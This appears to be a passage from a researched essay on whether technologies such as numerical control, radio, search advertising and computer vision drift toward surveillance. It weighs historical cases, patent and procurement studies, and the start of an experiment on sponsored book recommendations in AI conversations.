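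Historians disagreed about Noble's book. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary by a former student in the history journal *Technology and Culture*, reviews the dispute. David Brody, a labor historian who shared Noble's interest in workers' control, called his approach dogmatic and pointed to a gap between what the military wanted and what companies wanted. That gap is a serious problem for the argument, because the Air Force's reasons for funding a technology don't explain why a factory manager would buy it. Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but thought Noble was careless about chronology and neglected economic explanations.

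B. Kuttner, president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, raised a more practical objection in a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that the main users of numerical control were small workshops. Nine in ten firms in the tool and die trade had fewer than fifty employees. Small workshops liked the technology because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, too many to cut by hand and too few to justify a special machine. Kuttner had never seen the switch to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. He accepted that aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting, but said they owned under 10 percent of the machines.

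James Fallows, who had reviewed the book favorably but doubted that automation almost inevitably strips workers of skill, replied with survey figures from 1983. Plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 percent of the numerically controlled equipment, so Kuttner was wrong about who owned it. But the same plants had 60 percent of all machine tools, so large employers were no more drawn to numerical control than to machine tools in general. This weakens the view that big management wanted numerical control for a special reason. However, the machines were cheaper by 1983, and the figures are weak evidence about the 1950s, when firms bought the machines mainly with Air Force subsidies.

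Later evidence shows that manufacturers had an ordinary business reason to buy numerically controlled tools. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, an economic study of the years 1970 to 2010, found that industries more exposed to computerized numerical control raised their output per worker and employed fewer production workers. Union members were largely spared the job losses, so employers' power was limited. However, the study doesn't compare numerical control with record-playback, and nobody spent $62 million on improving record-playback. An early subsidy may permanently decide which technology is adopted. In Acemoglu's model, research is most likely to concentrate on a single technology when the two are close substitutes, as these were for many parts.

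Noble's evidence therefore shows who paid for numerical control much better than it shows why the alternatives lost. Even if he was right about both, numerical control isn't an example of surveillance, because it needs no data about workers. His argument supports the broader idea that some buyers will pay for power over other people, and that engineers will design technology to provide it.

### Technologies that began with medicine or trade

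X-rays are a counterexample because they spread first through medicine. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in November 1895, and by February 1896 doctors in Europe and America were using them to look at broken bones. Röntgen did not patent his discovery. Military surgeons began using X-rays later that year, for the same medical purpose. Airports did not widely X-ray luggage until the 1970s.

The telephone also began as a civilian technology, though it was used for surveillance sooner. Alexander Graham Bell's backers had hoped for a better telegraph, and from 1877 businesses were among the first customers. One early exchange, in Boston, ran over the wires of a burglar alarm company. New York's police were tapping telephone lines by 1895, but people still used the telephone mainly for conversation.

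The transistor is a mixed case. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, invented it in December 1947 without a military contract for the work. Hearing aids were the first consumer product to use it, at the end of 1952, and the company waived its royalties on them. But the armed forces paid for much of the work that made transistors cheap and reliable. By 1953 they were funding roughly half of Bell Labs' transistor work, and the Army had helped several manufacturers set up production lines.

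### What defense research does for civilians

If military buyers often pay for the early work, it matters how much of that work reaches everyone else. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) finds that 10 percent more government-funded research leads to 5 or 6 percent more privately funded research, using data on industries across OECD countries and on firms in France. Productivity also rises. Because governments may fund industries that were going to do well anyway, the paper estimates these effects from the changes in each industry's defense research funding that national defense research budgets predict. Those budgets depend more on wars and politics than on any one industry's prospects.

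Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, are less encouraging about defense. They examined every significant change in the research budgets of five American agencies since the Second World War and isolated those that neither the economy nor earlier expectations seemed to explain. When nondefense budgets raise the government's accumulated stock of research by 1 percent, business productivity eventually rises by about 0.2 percent. The effect becomes clear after 8 to 15 years, and the implied return on the spending is 140 to 210 percent. For defense research they find little evidence of a lasting gain within 15 years, although their estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. They suggest that secrecy may limit the spread of defense research, and that defense money goes mostly to developing products, while nondefense money funds more basic research.

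The two results may be compatible. Fieldhouse and Mertens also find that private research rises after defense research budgets increase, but that the rise later reverses. A study that follows an industry for a few years could record the rise but end before the reversal.

The results also depend on the period studied. *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending* (Antolin-Diaz and Surico, 2025) uses 125 years of American data and concludes that military spending does raise productivity in the long run, because it shifts public money toward research. Its data include both world wars, while Fieldhouse and Mertens's data start in 1948. Research in the Second World War may have been unusually useful to civilians.

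Defense and nondefense spending are also hard to separate. Most of the extra nondefense money in Fieldhouse and Mertens' data went to NASA, whose moon program was a contest with the Soviet Union. All three studies measure broad spending, so they can't predict whether a particular military tool, such as a targeting system, will find a good civilian use.

### How to draw a fair sample

Famous historical cases can't show what share of all technologies were first used for war or state control, because they leave out the technologies that weren't. Lists of AI surveillance have the same problem. A fair sample has to come from a list compiled for another purpose.

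*Economic Transformations* (2005), by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, lists 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology, as part of a study of long-run economic growth. None of the six technologies in the table above is on the list. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, later set out the criteria for inclusion. A general-purpose technology develops together with the technologies that support it, makes many new inventions possible, and helps to transform the economy and often society. It has no close substitute and a wide range of applications, and it starts out crude. Military origin is not one of the criteria.

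Fourteen of the 24 technologies date from the steam engine or later. Armed forces were clearly the first large users of two of these, the airplane and the computer. Nine were first used in trade, private life or medicine: the steam engine, the factory system, railways, the iron steamship, the internal combustion engine, electricity, the motor vehicle, lean production (Toyota's way of running a factory with little stock and waste) and biotechnology. The other three are arguable. Mass production owes something to government arms factories as well as to Ford's car plants. The internet had a military funder but mostly academic users at first, and nanotechnology is too loose a label to have a single first use. Depending on how these three are counted, armed forces were the first large users of two to five of the fourteen, or 14 to 36 percent.

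Another reader might classify some of these differently. A proper study would have at least two people classify every entry separately, under a written rule for what counts as a first large use. The rule would also have to cover dates. Bekar and colleagues point out that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was by 1990, with no obvious moment of change in between. They now count lasers as a general-purpose technology too. The economic historian Alexander Field, whose criticisms they answer, doubts that steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to form a useful category.

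The list has a deeper bias because it includes only technologies that became useful across most of the economy, and so omits any that stayed with armies or police forces. It can show how often pervasive technologies began in war, but not what share of military technologies spread that widely. To measure that share, researchers would have to follow a set of inventions from the time they were new, including the ones that failed. The set might combine a random sample of one year's patents with whatever military work was secret at the time.

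## Historical cases: media paid for by advertising

Radio, like GPS, served armed forces before it served households. The US Navy began sending daily time signals from its shore stations in 1905, and Marconi's company sold news in Morse code to passenger ships. White's *Financing Radio Broadcasting (1898-1927)* says that the American government took over the whole industry during the First World War, and that the Navy tried and failed to keep it afterwards. The stations that began broadcasting to the public soon after the war had no obvious way to earn money from their listeners.

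### How American radio came to sell airtime

In 1898 a London engineering weekly asked who would pay to broadcast if people who hadn't subscribed could listen too. Few outsiders could read Morse code and stay up late enough to hear the news sent to ships, so the question hardly mattered until cheap receivers could pick up speech and music. In early 1922 Herbert Hoover, then the American secretary of commerce, estimated that over 600,000 people had receivers, up from under 50,000 a year before, as he recalls in *Radio Gets A Policeman*. By the end of that year there were more than 500 stations. Most sold no airtime. Their owners ran them for publicity, and performers appeared for free.

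In February 1922, the telephone company AT&T proposed to run radio stations as it ran telephone lines, charging whoever wanted to speak. On 28 August, its New York station, WEAF, broadcast a talk promoting apartments in Queens. The developer paid $50 for ten minutes, according to Yellowstone Public Radio (2012), or $100, according to McLeod's *From Hawthorne to Hard-Sell*. It credited its talks with several thousand dollars in sales, but WEAF took in only $550 in its first two months of selling time. Other New York stations would carry the same programs for free.

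Officials disliked the idea. Hoover told a conference in February 1922 that it was "inconceivable" to let such a useful medium be "drowned in advertising chatter". The Radio Service Bulletin's *Report of Department of Commerce Conference on Radio Telephony* (1922) recommended banning direct advertising completely but letting toll broadcasting, as AT&T called its plan, "develop naturally under close observation". The government never adopted the report, and Hoover had little power to enforce it. A court had already ordered him to renew the license of a company whose signals interfered with others.

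Costs then rose as performers wanted wages, music publishers wanted royalties and AT&T wanted patent fees. People proposed a levy on manufacturers, coin-operated receivers that would unscramble the signal, and a yearly $2 tax on every vacuum tube, but none of these plans got far. In 1925 a committee set up by General Electric, Westinghouse and the Radio Corporation of America studied whether the companies could keep broadcasting without advertising. White reports that the committee concluded "there is no way".

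Hoover continued to complain about radio advertising for decades, but his other opinions had helped to bring it about. He opposed government broadcasting because he thought free speech was safer in private hands, and he doubted that anyone could find a practical way to charge listeners. Advertising was the remaining way to pay for radio.

### The same technology in Britain

British officials faced the same question in the same months but answered it differently, partly because of a misunderstanding. A Post Office official returned from the United States in March 1922 and quoted Hoover's warning of "frantic chaos" on the air. Hoover had been describing what would happen if ten million people used radio as a telephone. By May a member of parliament was applying the phrase to American broadcasting in general and describing a mass of advertising that barely existed yet. Prosser (2018) concludes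 in *Marconi Proposes* that officials and their allies misrepresented American radio, deliberately or not, and so strengthened the case for public funding. The officials had decided to ban advertising by the end of April, four months before WEAF sold its first ten minutes of airtime.

In May the Post Office met the companies that wanted to sell receivers. Godfrey Isaacs, the managing director of Marconi, pointed out that a station would cost at least £50 a day to run, and sales of receivers could cover this only until most buyers had one. He proposed a single company, owned jointly by the manufacturers. Another businessman suggested giving it part of the ten-shilling fee that people paid for a license to own a receiver. The result was the British Broadcasting Company, which at first also received a royalty on receivers. A government committee later recommended making it a public corporation,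 and it became the BBC, according to the Science Museum Group's *British Broadcasting Corporation*.

Manufacturers in Britain and the United States all wanted profit and needed programs to sell their receivers. The decisive difference was that Britain required a license to receive broadcasts, while the United States licensed only transmitters, so the British already had a way to collect money from listeners and the Americans would have had to create one. The selection claim therefore needs a qualification, because profit can select only among the sources of income that institutions make available.

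The ban did not end the demand for advertising. Radio Luxembourg began broadcasting commercial programs to Britain in 1933, and commercial radio started in Britain itself in 1973, according to Lamb (2023). Still, the ban kept domestic radio free of advertising for half a century, even though it rested partly on an exaggeration. Comparing only two countries can't establish how much of the contrast was due to the license, since they also differed in size and in their attitudes to public ownership.

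Early radio advertising could be manipulative. McLeod describes how John Brinkley, a medical fraudster in Kansas, used his own station to promote goat-gland implants to men worried about their vigor. But early radio advertising was not surveillance, because a station couldn't tell who was listening.

### From research network to advertising

The internet also started with public money and a ban on advertising. The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for a long-distance network, NSFNET, that linked universities and research centers. NSF's *Acceptable Use Policy* barred most use for profit and let users announce new products for research or teaching, "but not advertising of any kind". The few commercial networks set up their own exchange in 1991 to pass traffic directly to each other, according to the Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone*. NSF's website gives March 1991 as the date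 NSFNET opened to commercial traffic, but Curran (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, recalls significant changes in both 1991 and 1992.

The NSF shut the network down in 1995 and left the internet to private companies. Two years later a White House policy paper urged governments to take a "non-regulatory, market-oriented approach" to online commerce. As in 1922, officials left the market to determine who would pay.

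A website, unlike a radio station, could recognize a returning visitor. The advertising company DoubleClick used this ability to follow people across many sites and choose banner ads for them. While that business was growing, two Stanford doctoral students, Brin and Page (1998), described a new search engine called Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. They predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

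The top result for "cellular phone" in Brin and Page's prototype was a study of how phones distract drivers. A search engine that sold ads to phone companies would struggle to justify that result to them. A major search engine failed to show an airline's homepage to people who typed the airline's name, and the airline had bought an expensive ad linked to that name. With a better search engine, the airline would not have needed the ad. Brin and Page worried even more about hidden bias. OpenText had reportedly sold top positions in its results, and the uproar helped to ruin it as a search engine, but a small, undisclosed ranking boost for friendly companies would be very hard to detect. They wanted a competitive search engine to remain in the academic world, where outsiders could see how it worked.

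Google started selling advertisements in 2000 and showed them separately from its ordinary results. This sponsored placement was not the hidden bias that Brin and Page feared most, but the incentive they described still applied, because users have less reason to click on an ad when the unpaid results are better.

### Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism

Zuboff (2019), in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, places the turning point at Google in 2001. Until then, by her account, the company had recorded what people searched for and clicked on only to improve its search engine. After the dot-com crash made investors impatient for revenue, Google began using the same records to predict which ads people would click on.

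Zuboff calls the data beyond what a company needs to improve its service "behavioral surplus". Companies use this surplus to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to businesses that profit from knowing. Those businesses become the customers, while users supply the raw material. More data makes better predictions, so companies have a reason to collect it in ever more places, including homes and cars, and eventually to shape behavior as well as predict it. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004, which Zuboff attributes to the discovery of behavioral surplus.

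Crain's *Profit over Privacy* gives a different history. DoubleClick had built surveillance advertising in the 1990s, but Google first succeeded by matching ads to searches instead. Someone who searched for Yellowstone saw ads for nearby campsites, whatever else they had done online. In 2005, when Google was worth over $100 billion, a private equity firm bought DoubleClick for $1.1 billion. Google turned to profiling later, as growth in search advertising slowed and Facebook became a threat. It completed its own $3.1 billion purchase of DoubleClick in 2008, and in March 2009 it began choosing ads based on the sites people had visited. From 2012 it combined each user's data across its services.

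Zuboff's and Crain's accounts agree more than they seem to. Google could use its records to learn that people searching for cameras click on one ad more than another, without keeping a profile of anyone. Those records are behavioral surplus in Zuboff's sense, but using them this way isn't surveillance as defined here, because the purpose isn't to influence an identifiable person. According to Crain, the most successful advertising business of the early 2000s operated without surveillance, which counts against the content claim, and then adopted it under pressure to grow, which supports the drift claim. In 2024, search still brought in three quarters of Google's advertising revenue, although search ads can now use personal data too.

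The writer Evgeny Morozov objected that what Zuboff presents as a new economic order is mostly ordinary capitalism, in which companies seek profit by whatever means they can. Zuboff writes that the business model she describes has spread from Silicon Valley to every economic sector. But American online advertising took in about $259 billion in 2024, less than 1 percent of the country's economic output, and Apple and Microsoft earn most of their money from devices, software and services that customers pay for. Zuboff could answer that advertising is only the first market for predictions, and that insurers and carmakers want them too. That may be right, but companies that want data don't necessarily earn much from it.

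Another critic, Cory Doctorow, argued that Zuboff takes the advertising industry's boasts about its powers of persuasion too literally. This objection is easier to test.

### How well advertising works

The best tests withhold an ad from a random group of people and compare their purchases with everyone else's. In one large set of these experiments, the median online campaign raised purchases and similar final steps by 5 percent. If 10,000 of a million people would have bought the product anyway, a 5 percent increase adds 500 buyers and doesn't change what the other 999,500 people decide. When researchers instead used statistical methods to compare people who had seen the ads with similar people who hadn't, the median estimate for the same kind of outcome was 24 percent with one method and 64 percent with another. Advertisers who rely on such comparisons can easily believe their ads work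 far better than they do.

Experiments often can't show whether an advertising campaign paid for itself. A World Bank blog post describes 25 experiments by American retailers, most with more than a million customers. Only 10 were precise enough to detect any effect on buying, and only 3 could distinguish a campaign that broke even from one that returned 50 percent.

eBay ran a test in 2012 that resembles Brin and Page's airline example. When it stopped paying for ads shown to people who searched for its own name, 99.5 percent of the lost clicks came through unpaid results instead. It then switched off its other Google search ads in part of the United States. Those ads had attracted some new and occasional customers, but most of the money had gone on reaching regular customers who would have bought anyway, and eBay lost an estimated 63 cents of every dollar it spent.

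Television advertising, which is less precisely targeted, also has poor returns. A study of 288 consumer brands found that more than 80 percent would have lost money by advertising slightly more. *How Often Does Advertising Really Pay Off*, a reply in the trade publication AdExchanger, notes that at least 11.2 percent of the brands earned a clear long-term return and that over two thirds had a positive return at some point.

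None of these results isolates the value of personal data. In 2019 Google removed tracking cookies from some of the ads on 500 large publishers' sites, and the publishers' revenue from those ads fell by 52 percent on average. The same year, the economists Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti found that a cookie raised one American media company's revenue per ad by only about 4 percent. Google has an interest in the larger figure. Its test also let advertisers move their money to users who still had cookies, which they couldn't do if everyone lost them.

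Doctorow's objection therefore holds against strong claims of mind control, but it is weaker against the content claim. Advertising can be very profitable for the platform that sells it even if it changes few decisions, as long as advertisers believe it works or a few extra sales cover the cost. Advertising with weak average effects can also seriously harm a minority, such as Brinkley's patients.

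### When a third party pays

Running a radio station or indexing the web for a search engine is expensive, but serving one more listener or user costs almost nothing. A price near zero attracts the largest audience, and advertisers will pay to reach it.

Suppose a service costs $1 million a year to run and would have a million users if it were free. Half of them would pay $4 a year and the rest nothing, while advertisers would pay $3 a year per user. Subscriptions would bring in $2 million and advertising $3 million. Either would cover the running cost, but the owner would choose advertising because it brings in more. If the paying half would pay $8 each, subscriptions would bring in $4 million and the owner would choose them instead. The owner could bring in $5.5 million by selling subscriptions to that half and showing ads to the rest, provided the subscribers didn't switch to the free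 version. If the owner can't keep out people who don't pay, as in early radio, only advertising brings in money.

The ordinary telephone never needed advertisers, because the company knew who its subscribers were, could disconnect them, and sold a connection that callers valued highly. But White notes that a telephone news service that began in Budapest in 1893 both charged subscribers and took money for reading out commercials. Cinemas can turn away anyone without a ticket. They show advertisements before the film, and studios accept money for featuring products in it, but audiences provide most of the income.

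Wikipedia is free to use and relies on donations, mostly small ones from millions of readers, although its enormous audience would appeal to advertisers. Volunteers write the articles, which keeps costs low for its size and gives the volunteers power. In 2002 many of the Spanish edition's contributors left to start a rival encyclopedia, partly because they feared Wikipedia would introduce advertising. For-profit companies seldom depend so heavily on unpaid people who can leave and take a copy of the product with them.

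Paid video streaming shows that subscriptions don't keep advertising out permanently. Hulu sold a subscription with ads from 2010, but Netflix streamed without them for fifteen years. Netflix introduced a cheaper plan with ads in November 2022, after losing subscribers in the first half of that year. In January 2024, Amazon added ads to the video service that its American Prime members already had and began charging $2.99 a month to remove them. Netflix still earned nearly all its revenue from subscribers in 2025, when advertising brought in about $1.5 billion, or roughly 3 percent.

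## Patent, procurement and trade data on AI surveillance

Patent registers and government purchasing records offer a fairer sample than a list of famous cases. Researchers have used both to study computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video. Cameras that recognize faces or follow people through a station depend on it. Computer vision is unusually well suited to watching people, so findings about it may not apply to AI in general.

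### Patents that cite computer-vision research

Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023), in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, collected more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, the field's most influential meeting. They linked these papers to more than 23,000 citing patents. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2025.

Six researchers read a random sample of 100 of the papers and 100 of the citing patents, all from 2010 or later. For each document, they recorded the most intimate kind of human data that the technology targets. They ranked body parts (such as faces and fingerprints) as most intimate, followed by whole bodies, spaces that people use (such as homes and offices), and other personal traces (such as a sketch of someone's clothes). By this standard, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extract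 data about people. Most of the rest don't specify what their images contain. Only one of the 100 patents, on identifying plants, is limited to something other than people.

Reading by hand also showed that researchers often count people as "objects". One paper on classifying objects never mentions humans in its text, but small print in a figure lists "person" among the classes.

The team used keywords to classify all 23,000 patents. They listed words that seemed to indicate surveillance, read ten random patents containing each word, and dropped the unreliable ones, such as "store", which usually referred to storing data rather than to a shop. That left 57 words and phrases. A patent counts as a surveillance patent if it contains any of them, and a paper counts as used in surveillance if at least one such patent cites it.

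Of the papers that patents cite, 71 percent meet this test. The share rose from half of the cited papers from the 1990s to 79 percent of those from the 2010s, and the number that meet it rose from 335 to over 1,800. Much of this increase came from the growth of the field, since patents cited more than three times as many papers from the 2010s as from the 1990s. If the share had stayed at half, the number would still have risen to about 1,100.

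The main figures did not change on publication. Nature Asia's *コンピューターサイエンス:コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025), a press release on the Nature paper, gives the same numbers of papers and patents, fivefold rise, and 90 and 86 percent figures. The 2023 preprint's abstract is slightly less precise, giving 90 percent for papers and patents together. The rise from half to 79 percent comes from the preprint.

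Kalluri and colleagues conclude that surveillance is the norm in computer vision, not the work of a few rogue groups. At 74 percent of the institutions with papers cited in patents, most of those papers are cited in surveillance patents. Trinity College Dublin, where one of the researchers works, names Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the three largest producers of such research.

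### How much the keyword test can bear

The 57 words include "surveillance", "prison" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "man", "office", "street", "friend" and "ad". A patent could pass because it contains the phrase "on the other hand". The ten-patent check guards against the worst errors, but the sample is small. Even if all ten patents used a word in the intended sense, the word could still have a different sense in up to a quarter of cases.

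The rule for papers inflates the result further, because a paper that several patents cite has several chances to qualify. About 11,000 of the 23,000 patents pass the test, roughly half, but 71 percent of the papers do. If every patent had an even chance of containing a listed word, a paper with one citing patent would have a 50 percent chance of counting as surveillance research, a paper with two would have a 75 percent chance, and a paper with three an 88 percent chance. If papers of the 2010s attracted more patents each, the share could have climbed toward 79 percent without any change in what the patents were for. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, though, which would have worked against such a rise. The share of *patents* that pass in each decade would be a better measure of the trend.

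The keywords also miss many patents. Human readers found data about people in 86 percent of the patents they sampled, while the keywords match only half. The definition behind the word list is a bigger problem than the list itself. Kalluri and colleagues count any gathering of, or attention to, data that can be connected to people, as individuals or as groups. That includes a car that detects pedestrians so it can brake and a robot vacuum that maps a living room. Neither is surveillance in the narrower sense, because neither is meant to influence or control the people it detects.

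They justify the wide definition by arguing that people become fearful and guarded once a system can watch them, whether or not anyone is looking. None of the 200 documents they read guarantees that the data will stay under the control of the person it describes. Some are explicit about controlling people, such as a patent that suggests automated patrols of the American borders with Canada and Mexico. Their argument fits cameras in a public square well but hardly applies to a braking system that discards its images.

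The links from paper to patent and from patent to practice are also weak. Applicants and patent examiners cite papers to show what was already known, so a citation doesn't prove that the invention relied on the paper. Applicants also have a reason to list every use they can think of, because a broader patent is worth more. Many patented inventions never become products, and police and intelligence agencies use some unpatented systems. A single elite conference also leaves out most of the field's research.

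### A narrower count of the same field

Surveillance research made up a much smaller share of papers in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022), which covered far more of the field. The researchers, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), trained software to identify the research problems a paper addresses from its title and abstract. They counted papers on six problems: recognizing faces, recognizing the same person on different cameras, identifying actions, identifying emotions, counting crowds, and detecting attempts to fool face recognition. Of about 260,000 English-language computer-vision papers published from 2015 to 2019, about 14,000 (5.5 percent) addressed at least one of the six.

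| Method | What counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand reading | Papers that extract data about people | 100 conference papers | 90% |
| Hand reading | Patents that extract data about people | 100 citing patents | 86% |
| Keyword test | Papers cited by at least one patent with a listed word | Conference papers that patents cite | 71% |
| Keyword test | Patents with a listed word | About 23,000 citing patents | About half |
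| CSET count | Papers on one of six surveillance problems | About 260,000 papers | 5.5% |

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. CSET's researchers counted papers by their subject, while the keyword test depends on the wording of patents that later cite them. A paper on removing grain from photographs would not enter the CSET count, because the method is as useful for wedding pictures as for security footage, but it would pass the keyword test if one citing patent mentioned a street. The 71 percent figure also excludes papers that no patent cites, which the 5.5 percent figure includes.

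Acharya and colleagues deliberately kept their count narrow, leaving out vehicle tracking and general methods. Adding papers that mention broad terms such as "video surveillance" and "public safety" would have raised the share, but to less than 7 percent. The count is too broad in one way, because it includes face recognition, which is also used for purposes such as tagging friends in photos.

The CSET figure is the better estimate of how much research aims directly at watching people, but it understates how much research helps with surveillance. For example, a much-cited 2019 paper on recognizing people across six supermarket cameras owed most of its success to general techniques for training neural networks. One would expect this of a dual-use technology, and it makes any division of general research into surveillance and everything else somewhat arbitrary.

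The share of computer-vision research devoted to surveillance stayed fairly stable from 2015 to 2019, so surveillance research grew about as fast as the field as a whole. If surveillance were driving the field's growth, its share should have risen. Some areas of surveillance research did grow much faster, such as recognizing a person across cameras, where output rose from 150 to almost 600 papers a year. China produced more than half of those papers. But surveillance made up 6 percent of China's computer-vision research, close to the world average. The figure was 4 percent in the United States and the European Union, and between 7 and 8 percent in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

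### What Chinese police buy, and why

Purchasing records are better evidence of use than patents because they show that someone paid for the technology. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined nearly 3 million contracts that Chinese governments at every level issued between 2013 and 2019. They matched the contracts to 7,837 Chinese companies that make face recognition software, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies. In one 2018 contract, the police of a city in Heilongjiang province ordered a system able to cover at least 30 million people.

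They measured political unrest with GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports around the world. It yielded 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats in China from 2014 to 2020. They compared prefectures, which are administrative areas usually made up of a city and its surroundings.

Police bought more face recognition software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, the number of police contracts in the next quarter was 0.2 standard deviations higher. Buying rose only slightly before the unrest and faded in later quarters, which suggests that officials were reacting to it. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. Forces that acquired the software later hired fewer officers and a larger proportion of desk staff.

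The correlation could have another cause. A building boom, for example, might both anger residents and raise local government revenue. To rule this out, the economists used the weather, since storms can keep protesters at home and extreme conditions can provoke protests, but neither should otherwise lead police to buy software. They predicted unrest from 18 weather measurements and from whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China on the same day, then related police purchases only to the predicted unrest.

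The estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. That is probably too high, because the method splits the data at random and the result depends on the split. Across 100 splits, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the simple correlation. Weather alone, without unrest elsewhere, did not predict camera purchases, which suggests that cities were not buying cameras for bad-weather emergencies.

### Whether the software reduces unrest

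Beraja and colleagues measured how much unrest rose in different prefectures when the weather made it more likely. They used weather because places with more unrest buy more police AI, which would bias a direct comparison of places with and without it. The increase in unrest was about a quarter smaller where police had acquired one standard deviation more face recognition, and at least 50% smaller where they also had more cameras. Cameras without the software made no clear difference.

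Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and state banks, didn't have this effect either. That makes it less likely that the result only reflects well-run, technologically keen local governments having fewer protests. Still, prefectures didn't get the software at random, and in some versions the main estimate only just reaches the weakest conventional level of statistical significance. Police who are good at preventing protests may also be good at keeping them out of the news, which would look the same in GDELT. The economists reply that Chinese censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity.

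The contracts contain less information about how the software affects people. It might help police find organizers, or it might frighten others into staying home. They also don't record whether officers later found other uses for a system bought for use against protesters.

### What police contracts do for the companies

The study's most surprising result is that companies that sold to police then produced more software, including for commercial customers. China requires companies to register new software and major upgrades, so the economists could count each company's products before and after its first contract with police in a prefecture with recent above-average unrest. Over the next two years, a company produced about ten more products than would otherwise be expected, an increase of 49 percent. About three or four of them were for governments, five were for commercial customers, and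 the rest had no clear customer.

The police may have picked companies that were about to grow anyway. But the winners' output had not been rising unusually fast beforehand, and companies whose first contract came from a nonpolice body in a place with similar unrest gained much less. The gap between the two groups was about 5.5 commercial software products. After adjusting for the size of the company and the contract, it shrank to 2 and was not statistically significant, though it was 1.6 and significant in the version that used weather to predict unrest. The economists regard this adjustment as too strict, since money from a larger contract is one of the ways a contract helps. The software that sorted products by customer was also right only 72 percent of the time. Police contracts therefore probably increase commercial output, but the amount is uncertain.

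Beraja and colleagues think data is a large part of the reason. A company that works for the police can train its software on enormous collections of faces and video, and the improved software can then serve shops and offices. As evidence, they report that companies also developed more tools for storing and managing large amounts of data after winning police contracts. They find no sign that other companies suffered.

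State demand for surveillance can therefore help build a commercial industry, much as defense budgets can draw in private research. This supports only part of the selection claim. Companies pursued money and data, but, as with GPS, a government's choice determined what was profitable to sell. The software also moved from police work into commerce, the reverse of dual-use drift. Some of its commercial uses may also be surveillance, such as recognizing returning shoppers.

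Only 1,095 of the 7,837 companies in this industry, or 14 percent, ever had a public security contract. In an average quarter, a company released 2.4 products for commercial customers and 1.7 for governments. If state surveillance were by far the most profitable use of face recognition, more companies would probably have sold it, unless officials favored a few suppliers. They may have, since the companies that won contracts averaged 26 each. Product counts also don't show which sales earned the most.

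The economists don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI, or its success in AI mainly to repression.

### Exports and the number of countries

Companies that won police contracts in prefectures with unrest became three times as likely to start exporting. Exports were still rare, with only 176 recorded deals among all 7,837 companies. The records come from press releases, news reports and a published bibliography, so unannounced deals are missing.

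*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, finds that China is more likely than other countries to export face recognition, and that this advantage is larger than its advantage in other advanced technologies. Autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy it from China, above all in years of unrest at home. They are not especially likely to buy AI from the United States, or other advanced technologies from China. The pattern resembles the one among Chinese prefectures, but the evidence that unrest causes the purchases is weaker, because a government that is becoming more repressive may provoke protests and buy cameras at the same time.

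Companies outside China also supply AI surveillance. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), a report by Steven Feldstein for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, includes a bibliography of deals. Among them are a German company equipping the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and an Israeli one helping Brazil's federal police pursue drug smugglers. The report found governments using AI for surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Kalluri and colleagues cite it for the point that liberal democracies are among the major users.

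A count of countries measures how widely a practice has spread, but not how heavily each government relies on it. A government that scans faces at one airport adds as much to the total as one that watches every street. The count also doesn't rise when use grows in a country already on the list, and by 2019 the list included most of the largest buyers.

### Records that end before language models

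All of these records predate ChatGPT. The conference papers end in 2020, and the Chinese contracts and the country count date from no later than 2019. The technology has changed since. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, says older video analysis could recognize only a narrow set of objects that developers had laboriously trained it on, and was often worse than advertised. Newer systems, called vision language models, apply the methods behind chatbots to images and can take instructions in ordinary words. A guard could ask one to find everyone who left a bag behind, even if nobody had trained it for that task.

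This could make surveillance cheaper and better, in which case the older records would understate today's demand. But language models also opened large markets largely unrelated to cameras, such as programming and office work. Patent registers and police contracts can therefore show rising demand for surveillance while its share of AI falls. Suppose a country spent 10 percent of its AI budget on surveillance, and that this spending doubled while all other AI spending grew tenfold. Police contracts would show rapid growth, but surveillance would have fallen to about 2 percent of AI spending.

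## Experiments on selling through conversation

An ordinary online ad appears next to what a person is reading, while a chatbot can ask about the person's tastes, recommend a product and answer objections. The most direct test of how much this changes people's choices is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which compared sponsored placement with active steering in the same online bookshop.

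### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

In January and February 2026, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. Both they and the researchers expected that they would receive the book, but the researchers later had to pay them its price instead. A random fifth of the books each person saw were sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

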